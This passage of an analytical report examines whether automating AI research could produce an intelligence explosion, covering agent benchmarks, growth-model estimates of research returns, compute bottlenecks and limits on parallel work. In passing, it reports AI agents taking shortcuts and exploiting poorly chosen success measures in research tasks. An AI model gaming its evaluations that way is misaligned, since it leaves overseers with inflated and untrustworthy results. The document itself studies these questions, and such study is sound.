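It is also unclear how many of these methods would help build a frontier model. Si and colleagues did not test whether theirs worked on other data or at larger scale. The best weak-to-strong method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another failed on code. When Anthropic used its production training system to try one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The methods for reducing alignment failures carried over better, including to models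 up to 4.7 times as large, though frontier models are much larger still.

### Progress during 2026

*PostTrainBench* (2026) gives a starting point for judging the trend. An agent gets a base model, a target test and ten hours on one GPU to raise the model's score through post-training. In March, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. The developers had far more resources but were training for general use, while each agent could concentrate on one test, which helped in some cases. On a test of calling software tools, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to 89%, a higher score than Google's own post-trained version achieved.

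Researchers soon raised the scores by improving the harness, the software around the model, so some of the early shortfall was due to that software. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several improved harnesses, including one that organises the search for training data and another that gives the agent explicit steps for planning, training and evaluation.

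Agents also overlooked better methods that were already well known. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes agents that kept training on example answers, changing the data and settings, when reinforcement learning would have worked better. One agent finished with 47.76% on grade-school mathematics. When the researchers went back to an earlier point in its run and switched to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the score reached 65.20% within the remaining budget.

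The most recent results come from a broader set of tasks. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models on 45 problems from across AI development, with up to 12 GPU-hours per attempt. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is the theoretical best. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 29.7, and Fable 5.2 scored 27.4. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9.

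A rise of almost five points in a month is fast, but part of it could be chance, since each model made only three attempts at each task. Human researchers might also score well below 100, because the theoretical best is sometimes unattainable, so a score of 29.7 doesn't mean that AI is 30% of the way to matching them. The differences between kinds of work are more informative. Agents made real progress on post-training and infrastructure, but no model averaged more than 6.2 on pre-training, the stage that usually uses the most compute. The agents' failures included stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and taking shortcuts, and were similar to those Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI had seen in older models.

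### Why mathematics has been easier

In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, including Navier–Stokes, but they have a lot of trouble with a training algorithm that a university team published in January. The main reason is probably that testing whether an idea works takes a lot of resources.

Testing a training method requires training models with it. The scores vary from run to run, and a method that works better than others on a small model may work worse on a large one. By contrast, a computer can check a proof written in a formal language with little computation and get the same result every time, and a correct proof stays correct.

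Suppose scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, and a new method is one point better than the old one. By a common rule of thumb, detecting the difference reliably takes about 16 runs of each method. At 24 GPU-hours per run, as in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments on science questions, this comes to 768 GPU-hours, about a quarter of an agent's budget in InnovationEval. Detecting a half-point difference takes four times as many runs, which would use the whole budget on one idea.

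SDPO's 7.6-point advantage over GRPO would be obvious after a few runs. But an agent trying to reach that gain through a series of small improvements could easily miss them in the noise, or build on changes that only seemed to help.

A low success rate is also acceptable when ideas are easy to check. Aletheia was useful even though few of its proposed solutions to Erdős problems solved them as intended. By contrast, an agent that tested 200 ideas for training methods with one 24-hour run each on a single GPU would need 4,800 GPU-hours, and its results would still be very noisy.

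The cost of experiments affects how well models can learn to do research. Si and colleagues tried to train a model to have better research ideas, much as developers train models on mathematics, but with the result of each experiment as the reward. One version needed 1,024 GPUs to test a batch of ideas in parallel. Training improved the average idea but not the best ones. More ambitious ideas often led to code that failed to run, so the model learned to propose simpler ones. By the end, two simple changes accounted for 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch, up from 51 at the start.

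Famous mathematical problems also come with a precise statement of what would count as a solution. In machine learning, someone often has to choose the measure of success, and agents are good at exploiting a poorly chosen one. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in this kind of alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can raise their scores on without overfitting.

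Neither obstacle has to be permanent. Computing gets cheaper, and researchers may find small experiments that predict the results of large ones. AI reviewers, if reliable, could also check research at low cost. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so we don't know whether it would have accepted a good one.

### Judging ideas before testing them

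When experiments are expensive, it helps to know which are worth running. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this judgement in *TASTE* (2026) by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

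With 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about ten percentage points either way. So 60% is only slightly better than guessing, and a score below 50% doesn't show that a model has got worse. But there is no sign of the rapid improvement seen in coding. The more encouraging early results from P-Zero Research came from tasks with checkable answers.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a much larger test of how models choose what to work on. Six models read the literature in four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers people published in 2026. The models often picked the same tasks and general methods as people, but rarely the same concrete approach. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals nearly as well presented as the human papers, but much less likely to succeed. This fits Kirgis and colleagues'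 finding that agents start in a sensible direction but fail to turn it into a good study.

A model might also score badly because it has good ideas that nobody else has had. The expert ratings count against this explanation, because the experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper. However, the experts were predicting which ideas would succeed, and nobody ran the experiments to check. Experts in the late 1970s might have rated a proposal to revive trial-and-error learning poorly, when most of the field had moved on to other problems.

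## Whether research returns outrun diminishing returns

Even if AI systems learned to do all of AI research well, progress might not keep accelerating, because each discovery leaves fewer easy ideas to find. In a standard economic model, two numbers determine whether the automated workforce would grow fast enough to make up for this. Most estimates are fairly close to the threshold at which progress would keep accelerating, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

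### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to explain technological progress in whole economies. For AI, it takes the form

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software quality. If we set it at 1 today, it reaches 2 when AI systems can do the same work with half the compute. E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

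g = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, progress is only 1.6 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Ord explains that economists call this the "stepping-on-toes effect", and that the model normally limits λ to at most 1.

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found this kind of slowdown in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Improving computer chips at the usual pace, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

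Progress has continued because the number of researchers has kept growing. To hold the growth rate steady, E^λ must rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research labour then supports λ/β doublings of software quality, and this ratio is the return to research effort:

r = λ/β

If r is 2, doubling labour doubles quality twice, and if r is 0.5, labour has to quadruple for quality to double once. During steady growth the same ratio applies to cumulative research, because the total done so far doubles as often as the yearly amount.

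In Jones's account of the wider economy, better technology supports a larger population, which supplies more researchers. With fully automated AI research, better software would supply them directly. If an AI system needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

g = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down. So Bloom and colleagues' finding does not rule out an explosion, because progress can speed up while ideas get harder to find, as long as the workforce grows fast enough to make up for it.

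Ord says this is more a "labour explosion" than an intelligence explosion, since the AI systems become more numerous but not smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because a company could also work on making its systems more intelligent if that helped more.

### How fast progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues' example, in which the pace of progress becomes ten times today's after about 17 months, uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39. Each doubling of software quality, A, multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The pace reaches ten times today's when A^0.39 reaches 10, after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine.

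The model breaks down soon afterwards. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and the rest keep getting shorter by the same proportion, so even an infinite number of them would take only

4.5 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

This is a finite-time singularity, in which modelled software quality rises without limit before a fixed date. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something would stop the process first, so the useful question is how far it could go before then.

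The value of 1.40 for λ is also a problem. It is above the usual limit of 1, and it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. If automation increased research labour a thousandfold, progress would immediately become about 16,000 times as fast with λ = 1.40, compared with 126 times with λ = 0.7. Chan and colleagues' example avoids this jump by assuming that the first doubling after full automation takes as long as one does today.

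The table keeps that assumption and changes the two exponents.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Total improvement in software before the pace is tenfold | Time until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 130,000-fold | 32 months |
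| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% | – | Never |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 123% | – | Never |

The top three rows have the same r, but reaching a tenfold pace takes almost twice as long with λ = 0.7 as with λ = 1.40. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does depends on the difference between λ and β.

A lower λ also means that software has to improve much more before progress becomes ten times as fast, and it may not be possible to improve it that much. If software could become at most 10,000 times as good, then with λ = 0.7 and r = 1.39, progress would be about six times as fast as today when software reached that limit.

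In the bottom row, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. The nine doublings that took 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example would take about nine years, compared with 40 months if today's pace continued.

### Estimates from past progress

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency doubles every 8 months while the number of researchers doubles every 12, r is 1.5. But a steady trend shows only this ratio, so the top three rows of the table would fit the same history equally well, even though they imply different future speeds.

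Chan and colleagues took their exponents from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and averaged them over three fields of AI. Ho and Whitfill admit that a λ above 1 is unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate each exponent well, but hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate. If they are right, the evidence that progress would accelerate is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate in months.

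Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic work. For language models, they counted papers labelled as both natural language processing and deep learning. (Chan and colleagues describe this as a count of authors, but Ho and Whitfill write in their appendix that they counted papers.) Their only measure of progress was the average rate of efficiency growth in each field.

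Paper counts miss ideas from other fields. Transformers, for example, rely on "residual connections", which were heavily inspired by work in computer vision. Counting research in neighbouring fields would raise r if that research grew more slowly than research on language models, because the input would then grow more slowly, and would lower r if it grew faster. Counting those fields would also bring in many papers that had nothing to do with language models.

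Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff and compute since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They estimate that efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and compute 3.7-fold. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. Using natural logarithms of the yearly growth, this gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

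This estimate is just below the threshold and about half their paper-based estimate for language models. The method leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on.

Computer chess has better data on progress, since chess programs have had ratings for many years. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* covers this case and notes that such detailed records are rare. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, lists the chess result alongside other published estimates. He adds his own estimate, dividing an average of several measures of AI efficiency by the growth of staff at leading AI companies.

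| Data | Source | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Papers on reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Papers on language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | Ho and Whitfill | 0.96 | – |
| Chess programs | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
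| AI efficiency and company staff | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The intervals based on papers are 90% intervals, and the other two are 95% intervals. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and that result deserves little weight because these intervals don't account for the possibility that papers are a poor measure of research. Chess, the field with the best record of progress, has the lowest central estimate, though we may not learn much about general AI from chess programs.

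The estimates also depend on what counts as efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates that range from a 3-fold gain per year for pre-training to a 10-fold gain per year for the whole development process. The 10-fold estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If research input triples each year, r is 1.0 for the 3-fold estimate and 2.1 for the 10-fold estimate.

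### Why growing compute may inflate r

All these estimates for modern AI come from years when compute was growing very fast. Methods like the Transformer help most in large training runs, so part of the measured improvement in software came from having more chips.

The value of r could depend heavily on the scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach's team that pre-training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of each efficiency gain by the logarithm of staff growth gives an r of roughly 1.07 at the largest scale and 0.47 at small scale. With a fixed stock of chips, the true value could be in between, which would mean progress slows.

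Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T:

C = min(A, T) · T

If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable. Improving A from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the company gets more compute. A researcher who looked only at the years when both were growing would see steady returns from better algorithms and no sign that they were about to stop.

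The past might be too pessimistic a guide because companies expected to have more compute each year, so they looked for methods that work at large scale. If they expected to have the same chips indefinitely, they would have more reason to look for ways to use them better. University researchers already do this to some extent.

Research also needs compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute accounts for two-thirds of research input and stays fixed, all their estimates of r should be divided by three, which puts all of them below 1.

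### Acceleration before full automation

AI systems still do only part of AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a test that doesn't assume full automation. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI being able to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or training compute.

The test is based on a feedback loop in which research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The strength of each link is the percentage change in its output caused by a 1% change in its input. Progress accelerates if the product of the three strengths is greater than 1.

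Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and that the return to research is about 1, meaning that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points at least double research effort, a gain of roughly 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

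The actual gain per point seems to have been below the 15% threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high.

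However, 9% is an average over a period when AI was quickly becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points, the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is just as uncertain. It would fall to about 7% under the estimate that efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and then even the 9% average would exceed it.

However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research input is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

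The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what to measure than for judging whether acceleration has begun. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

Progress could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Some parts of AI development have little room for improvement. For example, a chip-level routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI systems might quickly use up these gains, and further progress would then depend on parts of the work where they help less.

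An experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun suggests how this could happen. METR researchers compared what it costs people and AI agents to make training faster. They estimated from interviews with contributors that each 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. If this is typical, a very large automated workforce would have a much lower λ than human researchers. But the agents' results came from a single run, and newer models might keep finding improvements for longer.

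### Better researchers and more of them

The standard model treats research labour as a single quantity, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

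In his model, an explosion requires AI both to get more efficient and to take on new tasks. If it only gets more efficient, people become the bottleneck. If it only takes on new tasks, the company spreads the same computing power over more kinds of work and the automated workforce doesn't grow. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the smaller one determines whether progress accelerates.

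Tadepalli estimates that the return for capability is 3.45 and the return for efficiency is 1.07. He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and its growth rate accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest. The estimates he averages differ widely. One, based on the falling price of running open-weight models, implies a 3.2-fold gain per year. Another, which includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale, gives a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period from 2012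 to 2023.

The capability estimate seems to leave more margin, but it rests on little data. Tadepalli uses the length of tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much research it can do. For this he needs to know how much research time goes into long tasks, which he estimates from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while some research projects take months.

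His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. It treats AI that becomes better than any human at a task, such as choosing research directions, as doing the same work more cheaply. If superhuman judgement is worth more than any number of ordinary researchers, an explosion would be easier than he estimates.

### Feedback between software and hardware

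If improving software isn't quite enough to sustain acceleration, better hardware might make up the difference. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek, models feedback between fields of research. Better software provides more automated researchers, some of which can design better chips. Those chips then run more researchers, which can improve both software and hardware. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider how abundant AI could speed up other technologies and the economy as well as AI itself.

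Suppose that a 1% improvement in software makes software research produce improvements 0.8% faster. On its own, software's percentage growth rate would then fall, because its quality has risen by 1% but its speed of improvement by only 0.8%. Suppose the same is true of hardware, but a 1% improvement in either field also speeds up progress in the other by 0.3%. When both improve by 1%, progress in each becomes 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1% faster. This is more than the 1% rise in quality, so the percentage growth rate rises in both fields.

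With more fields, the calculation uses a matrix of how strongly each field affects the pace of every other one. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the loops reinforce one another, and in the example it is 1.1.

Chan and colleagues find that fast enough automation of research on both software and hardware could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks are hard to automate. This makes an eventual acceleration more plausible than estimates of r for software alone would suggest. The finding gives less support to the idea that years of progress could happen in a few months, because better chips take much longer to put into use than better software.

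Money creates a similar loop, because more capable AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening within AI companies. The loop could keep AI progress accelerating even if r is below 1, for as long as companies can find enough money, electricity and chips.

### An experiment that would separate λ from β

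Compute, staff and efficiency have all been growing together, so more years of the same data won't resolve the disagreement. An experiment could vary them separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute for experiments. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and propose a cheaper version that uses AI agents in place of people. Ho and Whitfill also recommend assigning compute budgets at random.

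The most informative version would give every team the same starting model and the same chips, but different numbers of AI agents. Comparing the teams' early rates of progress would give an estimate of λ. With 16 times as many agents, a team should progress 16 times as fast if λ is 1, but only 7 times as fast if it is 0.7. That difference is big enough to detect even in fairly noisy results.

The teams would then continue for several rounds with the same number of agents, to show how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. β is 1 if progress is half as fast once a model has become twice as efficient, and 0.5 if it is still 71% as fast. We need both estimates to predict how quickly progress would accelerate, and past trends can't provide them separately.

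The teams should also test their methods at several scales, though only a few companies can afford to do this with the largest models. A smaller experiment would still help, especially if it found that extra agents soon stop being useful. But if it found high returns, sceptics could reasonably ask whether they would last at a larger scale.

As a much cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but from people who decide how to divide a real budget between researchers and compute.

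## Computing power, training time and the length of one improvement cycle

Even if AI systems did all of a company's research, the company would still need chips to test ideas and time to train each new model. The growth model behind most estimates of r, the return to research effort, leaves out both.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute: running experiments, running the AI researchers and training the next model. These compete for the same chips when the stock is fixed, and a shortage of compute for any of them could slow progress. Experiments are the most disputed of the three, because a much larger workforce would want to run many more of them.

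### Whether labour can replace experiments

Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They use a standard formula from economics, in which research effort F depends on research compute K and labour L:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, sets how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but if σ is below 1, the amount of compute caps research effort, however much labour there is.

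The table shows what the formula gives if compute stays fixed and both inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | None |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

The condition for an explosion also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is 1, r has to be above 1/(1−γ), which is 3 if compute has two-thirds of the weight. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement in software to make the next one easier to find. If that were so, a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

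The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and is based on how companies respond to prices. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company with a σ of 1 will use ten times as much compute per researcher. With a σ of 2 it will use a hundred times as much, and with a σ of 0.5 only about three times as much. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages over this period, and compute per researcher rose enough to give an estimated σ of 2.58.

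Their second version of the model counts experiments instead of compute. Tests on tiny models may reveal little about what works at the frontier, so useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. Whitfill and Wu therefore replace K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

Here x measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If a test a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000.

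This version reverses the result. Each unit of compute became cheaper, but a frontier experiment needed so many more units that its price rose faster than wages. Companies still put a growing share of their spending into compute, which suggests that labour could not easily replace experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

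The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This fixes the ratio in the formula for E, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to the data and method used. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold between replaceable and irreplaceable.

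### Cheaper, smaller and better experiments

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, argues that compute would probably not hold back a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. He points out that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so better software increases the supply of both experiments and researchers.

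But the same efficiency gain also lets the company train a more capable frontier model, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same. Davidson has two answers, one of them historical. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against a σ of zero. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the measured software progress came from the growth of training runs, which weakens this evidence.

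His other answer is that researchers may not need near-frontier experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and think more research could plausibly improve these methods. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed x does not affect whether progress keeps accelerating. If AI systems raised x from 1 to 1,000 and then got no better at extrapolating, the company's useful experiments would increase a thousandfold, but only once. That single gain could still lead to a lot of progress, but to remove the ceiling, the systems would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller tests.

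Davidson also expects large savings from better choice and design of experiments. Economists' estimates of σ in other industries imply that unlimited labour would speed up work by a factor of between 2 and 100, and by about 6 in US manufacturing. He thinks a limit below 10 is implausible for AI research, because researchers can run smaller experiments and a washing-machine factory has no similar option. He bases this on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, since nobody has measured the limit.

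He also has good reasons to distrust the figures from other industries. Most of the studies cover periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas automation could change it many thousandfold. The studies count additional workers, but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. A factory might need decades to do this, but AI systems might reorganise a research programme within weeks.

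Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The difference hardly matters with ten times the labour, when research would go 2.8 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast if it is 1. With 100,000 times the labour, research would go 20 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 316 times as fast if it is 1. A company that could suddenly run the equivalent of millions of researchers might get close to the ceiling almost immediately.

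The ceiling also depends on the assumption that labour and compute start with equal weight. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's spending, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of about 8 instead of 32. Davidson himself estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

### Research steps that have to wait for each other

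More chips would not remove every delay. Suppose a research project takes ten experiments, each lasting a day, and the result of each determines what to try next. A million agents would still need ten days, unless they ran every possible sequence of experiments at once. With ten options at each step, that would mean running ten billion sequences.

The standard growth model allows for duplicated work but still assumes that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of today's engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds.

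Trammell proposes that research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide their work and combine the results. His example of such technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project. At any given time, the available tools can use only a limited amount of effort, and raising that limit is itself a research problem.

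He identifies two sources of delay in AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments, because many of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only technological advances such as faster chips shorten each one. The other is coordination, since a million agents are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

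AI systems can coordinate more easily than people in some ways. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without a training period, so switching from people to AI might greatly increase the number of researchers who can work together. The copies also share blind spots, though Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human teams.

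What happens after automation then depends on how fast the limit on parallel work rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the standard model still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than software improves, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

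In this model, an explosion still requires an r above 1, but that is no longer enough. Trammell still thinks automating research would probably lead to an explosion, and objects mainly to how confidently people estimate its timing. Researchers have barely studied the new quantity. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem like the NanoGPT speedrun to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, then testing how much that point moves with better coordination tools.

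### Why the shortest possible cycle matters

In Chan and colleagues' example, modelled software quality rises without limit after about 19 months. This result depends on the assumption that improvement is continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In reality, improvement comes in rounds. An AI system has to find an improvement, and a person or an AI system has to build it into a working system, before that system can help with the next one.

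Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that it determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible. Let Tₙ be the time the nth round takes and ΔAₙ the gain in capability from it. A singularity occurs only if both of these are true:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

The first condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If every round takes at least a minute, at most 525,600 fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the year's total gain is finite, however large each gain is.

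The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple example in 1985. In it, as in Yudkowsky's later version, AI researchers speed up the computers they run on, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the doubling times (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) add up to 4 years, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new chips. The first four doublings happen on the same schedule, and then the process stops accelerating.

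| Time | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

With the minimum, growth settles at four doublings a year, which makes computers 16 times as fast each year. That rate is still extraordinary, but the growth is no faster than exponential.

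Rounds that keep getting shorter don't guarantee a singularity, because they may not shorten quickly enough. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, about 12,400 of them fit into ten years, and no finite period can contain them all. If they take 1 year, then 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many fit into about 20 months, so even a fixed gain per round would produce a singularity.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that the time per round of improvement can get arbitrarily close to zero. Even with a minimum round length, growth can be super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential curve. Suppose every round takes three months, and the rounds multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. Capability rises about 1,000-fold in the first year and 67-million-fold in the second, but it never becomes infinite. The same is true of any model with a minimum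 round length in which the proportional gain per round keeps rising without limit. In the usual continuous model, by contrast, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity.

This makes it hard to tell from early data what kind of growth is occurring. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be accelerating, but not necessarily towards a singularity. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

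He thinks a real explosion might go through several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at a rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, rounds shorten and growth accelerates. Once rounds are about as short as they can get, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as the systems approach a limit, which might come from the available data, the design of neural networks or the chips. This limit might be well below the highest possible intelligence.

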